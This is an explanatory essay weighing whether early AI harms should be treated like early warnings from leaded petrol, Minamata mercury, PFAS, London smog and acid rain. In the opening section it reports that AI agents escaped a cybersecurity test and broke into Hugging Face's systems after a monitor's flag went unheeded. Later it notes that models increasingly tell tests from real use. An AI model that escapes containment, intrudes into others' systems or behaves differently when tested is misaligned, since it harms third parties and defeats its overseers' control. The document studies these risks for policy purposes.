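# Early AI harms as warnings: what pollution and climate history can and cannot teach

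## What does it mean to treat an early harm as a warning?

An early-stage harm is damage, or a failure that could have caused damage, that appears while people still use a technology on a small scale. Several pollutants first hurt a few people in one place and became global problems decades later. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this history that small failures of AI systems are early warnings, and that developers and governments should deal with them before the systems go into wide use.

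In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became violent and snatched at imaginary insects. They had been making tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, and five died within a week, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). Only ten of the 45 men on the job showed no symptoms, Time's *Science* column reported. Companies resumed adding lead to petrol after a brief pause, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) dates the end of its use in ordinary cars to 2021.

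In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

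In both cases, somebody had to judge whether the event was a local mishap that called for better ventilation or a better-sealed test environment, or the first visible part of a much larger hazard. If nobody could tell yet, what should they have done in the meantime?

### Incidents, near misses, precursors and warning shots

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a significant action its operator had not authorised. One example, listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), is a $25.6 million fraud that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the term more narrowly, limiting it to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls a potentially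 harmful event an "AI hazard". The wider definition is more useful for agents, because an operator would want to know that an agent had given itself administrator rights even if the agent never used them and hurt nobody.

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not, such as when two airliners nearly collide but land safely. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes a long-standing assumption in engineering culture that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. The nuclear and chemical industries draw on this assumption. If it is right, people can learn about disasters from near misses without having to suffer one.

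A *precursor* is a small failure that shares a cause with a possible large one, and so provides information about it. For example, an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant might be unable to start on a day when the plant doesn't need it. This does no harm, but the same fault during a blackout could help to damage the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has quantified the risk from precursors since 1979, through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Staff review the reports that plants file on operating events. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. For broken or degraded equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant"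 precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. An NRC summary of one decade counted 138 precursors; the most recent significant one it listed was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had several degraded conditions at once.

The NRC can do this because it has a model of each plant, which its staff can use to work out what else would have had to fail for an accident to happen. Without such a model, calling something a precursor is closer to a hypothesis. People also disagree about how long before an accident a precursor can occur. *A Note on Definitions*, an appendix to the Academy's volume, reports that some people include shifts in an organisation's culture, while the volume itself counts only events in the chain that leads to the accident.

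A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk obvious to the public or to governments. The Bayway poisonings were one, at least for a while. They made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. An event is a warning shot because of its effect on an audience and a precursor because of its causes, so it can be one without being the other. The public may be frightened by an event that shares no cause with anything worse. That can end in a *false alarm*, a warning that led to action against a hazard that was not real or was much smaller than feared. A true precursor may also go unnoticed in a log file that nobody finishes reading. It then becomes a *missed warning*, a sign of a real hazard that people had available and did not act on.

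A warning can tell engineers what is wrong. Investigators take apart a crashed airliner to find the part or procedure that failed, so that airlines can fix it across the fleet. A warning can also move people to act when they would otherwise have left things alone, as the Bayway headlines moved city officials. The Hugging Face attack has served both purposes. Axios reported that OpenAI's inquiry found the company's own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. Globaia's *Already Happening* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who read the agents' transcripts, who doubted that the world would get "such a clear warning shot" again in time. Engineers need logs and a fault they can reproduce, while officials and voters seem to respond more to victims they can picture. If a company quietly repairs the fault, officials and voters may have nothing to respond to.

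### The argument, premise by premise

Put as plainly as possible, the case for acting on early harms runs like this:

1. Some small failures share causes with large ones.
2. Wide deployment multiplies the harm.
3. Correction gets harder after deployment.
4. Acting early costs less than the expected harm.

Therefore developers and governments should deal with early harms first, before wide deployment.

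The word "some" makes the first premise easy to accept and hard to use. Surely some small failures share causes with large ones. The conclusion, though, is about early harms in general, and to get there one needs a way to tell the precursors from the noise, or else a reason to treat all of them as precursors. The makers of leaded petrol fought on exactly this ground in 1924, when they said that the additive was safe once diluted, whatever the concentrated stuff had done to refinery workers. Two later questions test the premise, *When was a local poisoning the first sign of global contamination?* for pollution and *Do small AI failures predict large ones?* for AI. There is also an unstated step, that dealing with the small harm removes the cause of the large one. It might only remove the symptom that people had noticed, which is the point of asking *Why did cleaning up coal smoke not prevent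 acid rain or climate change?*

Premise 2 is partly arithmetic. Lead had poisoned a few dozen men at a refinery, and *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* describes how the exhaust of hundreds of millions of cars spread it everywhere on earth. Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI systems, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write. But more users means more harm only if the fault is in the product they share. A flaw in a model reaches everyone who uses that model, while a mistake in how one company set up one test may affect only that company. The cases are in *What early harms has AI produced so far?*, and *Where does the comparison between AI and pollution hold, and where does it fail?* covers whether they spread in anything like the way a pollutant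 does.

The same comparison tests premise 3, and the most relevant kind of pollution here is a *stock pollutant*. It builds up because people release it faster than nature removes it, whereas noise stops when the machine stops. Suppose a factory releases 5 tonnes a year into a lake and natural processes remove a tenth of whatever is there each year. The amount in the lake climbs towards 50 tonnes, and if the factory then shuts, half of that is still in the water more than six years later. Lead behaves like this in the body, which is why Angrand and colleagues find blood levels still falling in several countries after the last leaded petrol had gone. AI has no obvious chemical stock, and a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers fairly quickly. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, because anybody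 can download and keep its trained parameters.

The fourth premise is a claim about quantities. Write *p* for the probability that the hazard is real, *H* for the harm if it spreads unchecked, *r* for the share of that harm which early action would prevent, and *C* for the cost of acting. Premise 4 then says that

*C* < *p* × *r* × *H*.

To use invented figures, if a $10 billion harm has a one-in-ten chance of happening and a measure would prevent half of it, early action is worth up to $500 million. If only one such warning in a hundred is real, the limit drops to $50 million. Even when the inequality holds, acting now must also be better than waiting, learning more and acting later. That depends on premise 3, because waiting would usually be better if late correction were almost as cheap and effective as early correction. Early restriction can also limit what engineers learn, since failures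 in real use teach them a good deal. *How often were early warnings wrong, and what did acting on them cost?* gives some idea of *p* and *C*, and *When is it reasonable to act on weak evidence?* covers what to do when nobody can estimate *p* at all.

There is a further trouble with premise 4, which is that *C* and *H* often land on different people. Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people other than those who cause it and profit from the activity. A household that burns damp wood gets the warmth, and the neighbours get the smoke. In the same way a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, pays for a delay itself, while strangers may bear most of the harm that the delay would have prevented. The first people to see an early failure are often inside the company, so the inequality can hold for society as a whole and give them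 little reason to act. This is why the argument also needs an answer to *What makes governments act on a warning?* and to *Which rules would let early AI harms be acted on before wide deployment?*

### Too early to know, too late to change

Premise 3 is half of an older puzzle, usually called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become costly and slow. His short version, which the critic Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

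Early harms seem to offer a way out of Collingridge's dilemma because they provide evidence about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. They reduce the early uncertainty about those effects, but they don't make an established technology easier to change. A lack of evidence is also not always the problem. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* records that in April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the danger. Collingridge knew of this difficulty too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes what he called the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts come to dominate a field. He named it after the leading scientific authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for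 safe exposure.

Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover early and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. One measure of corrigibility is "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money. A supply system of many small units does better by this standard than a few huge plants, though it gives up economies of scale. His examples of technologies with low corrigibility included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

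Genus and Stirling discuss another of his ideas, that people who know little about a technology may still learn how to avoid big mistakes from similar past decisions. Comparing AI with leaded petrol is an attempt to do this, and it is useful only to the extent that the two cases are alike. They also report a criticism that the split between an early and a late stage is too simple, because technology and society keep shaping each other throughout development. This seems a fair point about AI, since developers keep changing systems that people already use.

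Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this puzzle for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". The capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk introducing ineffective or harmful measures and may entrench them, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. In Collingridge's dilemma, the early problem was ignorance and the later one was that the technology had become entrenched. Acting early is more of a problem in the 2026 version because a bad rule can become entrenched too. *Irreversibility*, meaning that a harm or decision cannot be undone without unacceptable losses, may therefore count against acting early as well as against waiting.

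Some of the evidence that should give early warning is also unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. The evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but thin for risks that depend on future capabilities, where researchers must rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. This favours acting despite thin evidence, though how strongly depends on the version of the principle.

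## When was a local poisoning the first sign of global contamination?

Most of the history behind the argument concerns three chemicals. Refiners added lead to petrol, a factory at Minamata in Japan released mercury into the sea, and chemical companies made PFAS, a family of fluorinated compounds that hardly break down. Lead and PFAS fit the pattern of a local poisoning followed by global contamination fairly well, but mercury fits it badly because most of the world's mercury pollution came from sources other than the Minamata factory.

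### Leaded petrol

Others had died before the five men at Bayway in October 1924. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports at least six deaths from September 1923 onwards at two other sites, a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. New York Times reporters later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at Deepwater, where a local editor told them that DuPont suppressed such news.

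Officials had a warning before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive with colleagues at GM, replied that they had given the question serious thought but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. One of Cumming's directors had argued against a government study, saying that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

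GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to run animal experiments. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive for GM and its partners, had won the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to one another. The Bureau released its reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death.

On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought companies, doctors, trade unionists and officials together in Washington. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he opened by telling them that no federal law let his service control the sale of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson of Yale used measurements of carbon monoxide in traffic to estimate that a man who spent ten hours in a busy New York street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead, and said garage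 workers would take in far more. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly poison a man.

Defenders of leaded petrol pointed to experience. A naval officer had just flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face, and he felt fine. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that any poisonings should already have shown up in 27 months of public sales. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that few people knew Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. Both men were looking for the quick, obvious illness that concentrated tetraethyl lead had caused in the factories. Henderson was worried about a slow accumulation that neither of them could have noticed by then.

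Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist who worked with the industry, told the meeting that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard" in handling it or in its exhaust. Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away such a useful material on the basis of opinions. This is the *Kehoe rule*: a product stays on sale until somebody proves that it does harm. The rule had some justification, since nobody can prove that a product is harmless in every way, and leaded petrol did let engines get more out of each gallon. But it only protects people if somebody independent is looking for the harm and has the time, money and access to find it.

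The conference debated whether leaded petrol should stay on sale while a committee investigated it. New York State's health commissioner proposed that sales stop until the committee had reported. An official from Pennsylvania objected that with no sales there would be no exposed people to study. Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that researchers could get leaded petrol for tests without a return to general sale. Ethyl had already suspended sales voluntarily, and its representative Frank Howard was inclined to agree that they should not resume yet, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference demanding a halt. The delegates dropped the demand and praised the company's decision instead. They also asked for an investigation funded entirely with public money.

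Cumming's committee took seven months and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure and wider use might cause chronic disease, and said that the investigation must not lapse. Needleman and Gee report that the Public Health Service never followed up, and that for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. According to Kovarik, 90 percent of American petrol contained tetraethyl lead between 1930 and 1976.

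Kehoe ran the industry-funded laboratory, and his main finding rested on a flawed control group. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their excreta, so he concluded that lead was naturally present and could not be doing much harm. After critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too, in the people, their food and their utensils. He took this as confirmation, but it did not show that the amount was natural or safe.

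Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, began studying lead contamination because stray lead kept getting into his samples. To find its source, he and his colleagues measured lead in tuna from deep in the Pacific, in mummies buried before the Iron Age, and in datable layers of Greenland ice. These gave him a baseline from before the contamination, which Kehoe had never had. Needleman and Gee summarise his 1965 paper as putting current lead exposure at about 100 times the natural level. Elsewhere they credit him and his colleagues with an estimate that human bodies contained about 600 times the natural amount. Either number contradicts the idea that typical levels were natural. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts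 with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Lead left American petrol partly because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which car makers planned from 1970 to fit to meet new limits on other exhaust gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead. It issued one in 1973 and Ethyl sued. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". This reversed the Kehoe rule, 51 years after the conference. Japan was the first country to regulate the additive, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, and West Germany cut the permitted amount to 0.15 grams a litre in 1976. The United States finished its phase-out in 1995. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

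Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Needleman and Gee give these averages for American children, in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood:

| Year | Average blood lead |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13.7 |
| 1991 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 2.0 |

Petrol did not account for all of the fall in blood lead, since manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans and house paint. But blood lead levels closely followed the use of leaded petrol, as *Lead in petrol* (1990) found in national surveys, and city air got cleaner over the same years.

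The delay did great harm, though nobody can measure it exactly. An analysis of seven groups of children associated a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms with a loss of about six IQ points, a larger loss than for the next 10 micrograms. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that lower lead levels were worth between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's American births. A fair account would subtract what an earlier switch would have cost. Alcohol blends were the best-known alternative. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 in a car fueled by one, though he thought that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The companies might have found something cheaper if they had been required to look.

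Bayway was only partly a precursor to the wider contamination. The refinery workers had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead, which can cause psychosis and death within days. Drivers and children took in small amounts of other lead compounds from exhaust, and the damage was slow and mostly invisible. The industry was right that motorists would not start hallucinating as the workers had. But lead's tendency to build up in the body connected the two harms, and doctors had known about it for generations. The deaths got people to pay attention, but the existing knowledge of what lead does to painters and plumbers was better evidence of what would happen.

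### Mercury

*Two Outbreaks of Minamata Disease and the Struggle for Human Rights* describes how a five-year-old girl fell ill in late March 1956 in Minamata, a small city on the Japanese island of Kyushu. The hospital that treated her belonged to Chisso, the chemical company that dominated the town. On 1 May, the hospital's director, Hajime Hosokawa, reported an unexplained disease of the nervous system to the health authorities. Patients stumbled, slurred their speech and had convulsions. Chisso used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics, and the process created methylmercury as a by-product, which the company released into the sea. The methylmercury built up in fish and shellfish, which fishing families ate nearly every day.

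People suspected the factory early, because its wastewater had already ruined the local fishing. The Irish Environment obituary *R.I.P. Ishimure Michiko, 1928*, about the novelist who made the victims known in Japan, describes researchers considering one pollutant after another while Chisso gave no information about its waste. A British neurologist suggested organic mercury in The Lancet in 1958, and researchers at Kumamoto University reached the same conclusion in 1959. By then Hosokawa had fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. Needleman and Gee note that the company told him to suppress the result.

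Chisso instead signed an agreement with the victims at the end of 1959. It paid them small sums of "sympathy money", and in return they gave up any further claim, even if somebody later proved that its waste was the cause. The factory kept using the process until May 1968. That September, the Japanese government finally declared that methylmercury from Chisso had caused the disease, twelve years after the first patients were recognised and about four months after the discharge ended.

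The most direct harm from the delay occurred on another coast, in Niigata, where doctors identified the same disease in 1965. *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* places a second factory there, owned by Showa Denko. It made acetaldehyde in much the same way as the Minamata factory. About 700 people in Niigata eventually received compensation. Minamata was a precursor of Niigata in the strict sense, since the same known fault caused both poisonings. If officials had acted on the 1959 evidence and inspected every plant that used the process, they could probably have prevented some of the cases in Niigata.

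Victims then had to prove that they had Minamata disease. In 1977 the government tightened its criteria for recognising patients, which excluded tens of thousands of sufferers from compensation, according to *Minamata at 50*. A 1995 settlement paid many of them without certifying that they had the disease. *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (Takamine, 2022) still treats the matter as unresolved.

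People had been adding mercury to the world's air long before the Minamata poisoning was recognised in 1956. Chisso released an estimated 70 to 150 tonnes of mercury over several decades, and much of it settled in the mud of one bay. The United Nations Environment Programme put global emissions to air at about 2,200 tonnes for 2015 alone, so Chisso's entire discharge was less than a month's emissions at that rate. Small-scale gold mining accounts for more than a third of those emissions and coal burning for about a fifth. Mercury vapour from these sources can circle the globe before it falls into water, where microbes turn some of it into methylmercury.

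The poisoning in Minamata and global mercury contamination involve the same poison and the same route into the body, but hardly any of the same sources. Closing Chisso's drain in 1956 would have saved many people in Minamata but made almost no difference to the fish in a Canadian lake. People did learn from Minamata how mercury causes harm. *The Global Lessons of Minamata Disease* (Harada, 2005) describes the disease as the first known in which a poison passed through the placenta and damaged the foetus, which helps to explain why health agencies now warn pregnant women about certain fish. Governments agreed a treaty on mercury in October 2013 and named it the Minamata Convention. It came into force in 2017 and covers mining, products, industrial processes and emissions, most of which had nothing to do with Chisso.

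### PFAS

PFAS contain chains of carbon and fluorine atoms. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that almost nothing in nature breaks it, which makes PFAS useful in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and also long-lasting. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont bought the chemical from 3M and often called it C8, after its eight carbon atoms.

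Outsiders first noticed the harm in cattle. In the late 1990s a farmer, Wilbur Tennant, was losing animals that drank from a creek below a DuPont landfill. He hired a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who sued in 1999 and obtained the company's files through the courts. The files showed that DuPont's toxicologists had seen enlarged livers in test animals by 1961, and that in 1981 the company had found that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. In 1984 it found the chemical in tap water near the plant, and kept using it. The EPA later accused DuPont of failing to report the findings about the baby and the water, and in 2005 the company settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

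Everybody could see that the men at Bayway were ill, and people argued about whether the public was in danger. Parkersburg residents could not have that argument, because they did not know that they had been drinking PFOA. The early signs there were mainly laboratory results inside two companies.

Residents brought a class action, and the 2004 settlement created the C8 Science Panel, made up of three epidemiologists whom both sides accepted. The panel would decide whether there was a "probable link" between PFOA and particular diseases, meaning that a link was more likely than not. DuPont paid for the work. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories, and their median PFOA level was around 28 nanograms per millilitre, several times the national figure. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease,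 ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to many other conditions it examined. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 personal claims.

The panel used a legal standard and drew its evidence from people with unusually high exposure. It is harder to establish whether the much smaller amounts of PFOA in most people's blood cause the same diseases. The panel's conclusion about cancer has held up fairly well, though. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans.

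By the time the panel began its work, the contamination was already worldwide. In the 1970s two American scientists found signs of fluorinated chemicals in blood from ordinary blood banks and asked 3M about them. In 2000 3M announced it would stop making PFOS, a close relative of PFOA. The next year John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan reported PFOS in wild animals from many parts of the world, including Arctic polar bears. US government surveys soon found both chemicals in the blood of nearly all Americans. Parkersburg was one of the first places where anyone could study the harm, but other factories, treated fabrics and foam sprayed at airfields also released the same family of compounds.

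Governments have restricted these chemicals piecemeal. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, added PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. In 2024 the EPA set a drinking water limit of four parts per trillion for each, and in 2025 it said it would keep those limits but give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them. In January 2026, European Union limits for drinking water began to apply and France banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing. The early withdrawals helped lower average PFOS levels in American blood by more than 85 percent between 1999 and 2018. But a rule that names one chemical at a time can leave companies free to use similar ones. Companies often replaced the old compounds with newer members of the same family, and one of DuPont's replacements for PFOA later turned up in North Carolina's Cape Fear River.

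Much of the cost of PFAS contamination has fallen on people who never made the chemicals. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion towards testing and treatment, but that doesn't cover soil or other countries.

### How a local poison spreads around the world

Lead and PFAS spread from a few factories to the whole planet in similar ways. Companies sold products that contained or released the kind of substance that had already caused concern near their plants. Removing the lead from petrol would therefore have removed both the local and the global hazard, while better gloves and ventilation at Bayway protected only the workers. By contrast, coal smoke and carbon dioxide come out of the same chimney but are different substances, so cleaning up one need not reduce the other.

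The substance also has to persist. Lead is an element and cannot decay, and the fluorinated part of a PFAS molecule lasts so long that it is effectively permanent. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes how some stable chemicals also build up in living tissue, so that predators such as seals and polar bears carry far higher concentrations than their surroundings. The substance must travel too. Fine lead particles from exhaust reached Greenland, and PFAS move through rivers, ocean currents and air.

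Because production was rising, each year of delay added more contamination than the one before. Needleman and Gee's chapter includes estimates by von Storch and colleagues that road traffic in Europe emitted 31,000 tonnes of lead in 1955 and 119,000 tonnes in 1975, so emissions doubled about every ten years. When emissions double at that rate for long enough, each decade adds roughly as much as all earlier decades combined, so a regulator who waits ten more years for better evidence may be accepting twice the total contamination.

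The Kehoe rule does the most damage under these conditions. It requires proof of harm, which takes decades to gather because the harm is slow, and meanwhile the substance spreads. To show that lead or PFOA makes people ill, researchers need to compare exposed people with unexposed ones, and eventually there are no unexposed people left. Kehoe ran into this problem in Mexico without recognising it, and Patterson had to use ancient bodies and ice for comparison. Researchers can still compare people with more and less exposure, but this requires larger studies and can understate the risk. Delay therefore makes the burden of proof harder to meet.

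Many serious local poisonings were not early signs of global contamination. Masano's *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* lists itai-itai disease among the country's four great pollution diseases. It came from cadmium that a mine released into a river in Toyama. Cadmium is as permanent as lead, and the victims suffered terribly, but the outbreak stayed largely within one river basin because nobody put the mine's waste into a product sold to millions of people. Cases like lead are also famous because the warnings turned out to be right, so they cannot show how often such warnings are right.

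Still, the contrast with Toyama suggests that an official in 1925 could have asked how far the lead would spread, even though nobody could yet prove that exhaust would harm children. Anyone could establish that lead does not decay, that cars would release it into the street, and that the companies hoped to sell it to every motorist in the country. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, came close to making this point at Cumming's conference when she told the delegates that a factory could control its own conditions, "but how can you control the whole country?"

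## Why did cleaning up coal smoke not prevent acid rain or climate change?

Burning coal releases several pollutants. Smoke is mostly soot and tar from incomplete burning, sulphur dioxide comes from an impurity in the coal, and carbon dioxide comes from the carbon that supplies the heat. After a deadly smog in 1952, Britain set about getting rid of the visible smoke, and London's air became far cleaner. But this did not remove the causes of the larger harms. Sulphur from British and other European chimneys was acidifying lakes in Scandinavia, and carbon dioxide kept building up in the atmosphere.

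### The London smog and the Clean Air Act

For five days from 5 December 1952, smoke from fireplaces, power stations and furnaces hung over London in thick fog. *70 years since the great London smog* (Williamson, Moorcroft and colleagues, 2022) gives daily smoke levels of 490 micrograms per cubic metre on 4 December and 4,460 on the 7th and 8th. Sulphur dioxide stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 micrograms per cubic metre for three days in a row, compared with the World Health Organization's current guideline of 40.

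The usual estimate is about 4,000 extra deaths that month. The first government report counted no smog deaths after 20 December and suggested that influenza explained the continued high death toll that winter. *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952* (Bell and Davis, 2001) counted deaths through to February and estimated about 12,000. Influenza probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. A vaccine trial and the records of one general practice both imply 1,000 to 1,400 influenza deaths between 21 December and the end of February, when London had about 8,300 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier. But 12,000 is still a high estimate, because it attributes nearly all the extra deaths to pollution.

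London had experienced smogs for a century. Semb, in *Sulphur dioxide*, says that some were worse than the one in 1952 and that the city's air was improving by then. He thinks 1952 was different because people after the war would no longer tolerate smog. Scientists at St Bartholomew's Hospital had also measured the pollution as it happened, which made its severity hard to dispute.

The Clean Air Act of 1956 let local councils declare smoke control areas, gave households grants to convert their fireplaces, and restricted dark smoke from factories. It did much less to reduce sulphur, because fuel suppliers could remove only part of it from coal. A household could obey the law by burning smokeless fuel or by switching to electric heating, which often meant that a power station burned the coal instead.

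Progress was slow at first, and another smog killed about 800 people in 1962. From the mid-1960s, smoke and sulphur dioxide fell steeply in London. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to cleaner fuels such as gas, the closure or relocation of power stations, and the decline of heavy industry. The Act was therefore only partly responsible for the improvement, but the local problem did largely go away.

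### How a tall chimney moves pollution

Power stations and factories still had to keep sulphur dioxide out of people's lungs. The Alkali Inspectorate, which policed industrial air pollution, gained more authority in 1958, but the law set no emission limits and required only the "best practicable means". According to Semb, this meant in practice that plants that emitted more built taller chimneys.

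A standard model of a smoke plume shows why this works. On flat ground in a steady wind, the highest concentration that people downwind breathe is roughly proportional to

*Q* / (*u* × *H*²),

where *Q* is the amount the chimney emits each second, *u* is the wind speed, and *H* is the height the plume reaches. Suppose that a new power station emits twice as much sulphur dioxide as the old one but its plume rises twice as high. The worst concentration nearby falls by half, while the total amount going into the air doubles. The inspector's instruments would record an improvement, and it would be a real one for the people living there.

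Sulphur released high above the ground can travel for days. On the way it turns into sulphuric acid and sulphate particles, which fall in rain and snow. During the 1960s, European power stations released more and more sulphur from chimneys over 100 metres tall. The air near the ground still gradually improved, and people in the electricity industry were confident that the wind would dilute the sulphur until it did no harm.

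AirClim (2023), a campaign group, argues that the effort to banish the smogs helped to make acid rain worse. This is partly right. Total emissions would have risen anyway, because Europe was using far more energy, much of it from heavy oil containing 2.5 to 3 percent sulphur. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland increased their emissions tenfold between 1960 and 1985 for reasons unrelated to London's clean-up. But the tall chimneys sent more of the sulphur abroad and removed the local reason to emit less. *Do small AI failures predict large ones?* discusses how a repair can also hide a fault in software.

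### Acid rain

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852 and used the term twenty years later, but hardly anyone followed up his work. The ecologist Eville Gorham worked out much of the modern explanation between 1955 and 1963, and he said his research met a "thundering silence" (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*).

In October 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén published an article in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". It reported that rain, lakes and rivers had become much more acidic over the previous decade, and blamed Europe's growing sulphur emissions. Odén could show the change in acidity partly because he had years of measurements from a network that another Swede, Hans Egnér, had set up in 1947 to find out how much rain fertilised crops.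 The network had expanded across Europe in 1954.

Sweden took the matter to the OECD, where most members of the air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was losing the argument until he pointed out that instruments had detected radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests on other continents, and argued that sulphur could travel as far. The committee then agreed that acid rain might be worth studying.

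Eleven countries took part in the OECD study, which began in 1972. It combined emission records, air and rain measurements and computer models to estimate how much of each country's sulphur came from each of the others. The researchers called the resulting tables "blame matrices". In 1977 they concluded that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every country. By 1981 about 18,000 of Sweden's 85,000 large lakes had acidified, and the acid was seriously harming fish in half of them, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean air*.

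Governments from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. It committed them to share data and to reduce harmful emissions as far as possible, but it set no numerical targets. In 1985, a group of countries agreed to the first target, a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions, but Britain and Poland did not sign. A 1994 agreement used "critical loads", the largest amounts of a pollutant that an ecosystem can take without unacceptable change. Negotiators could then aim cuts at the places where sulphur was doing the most damage.

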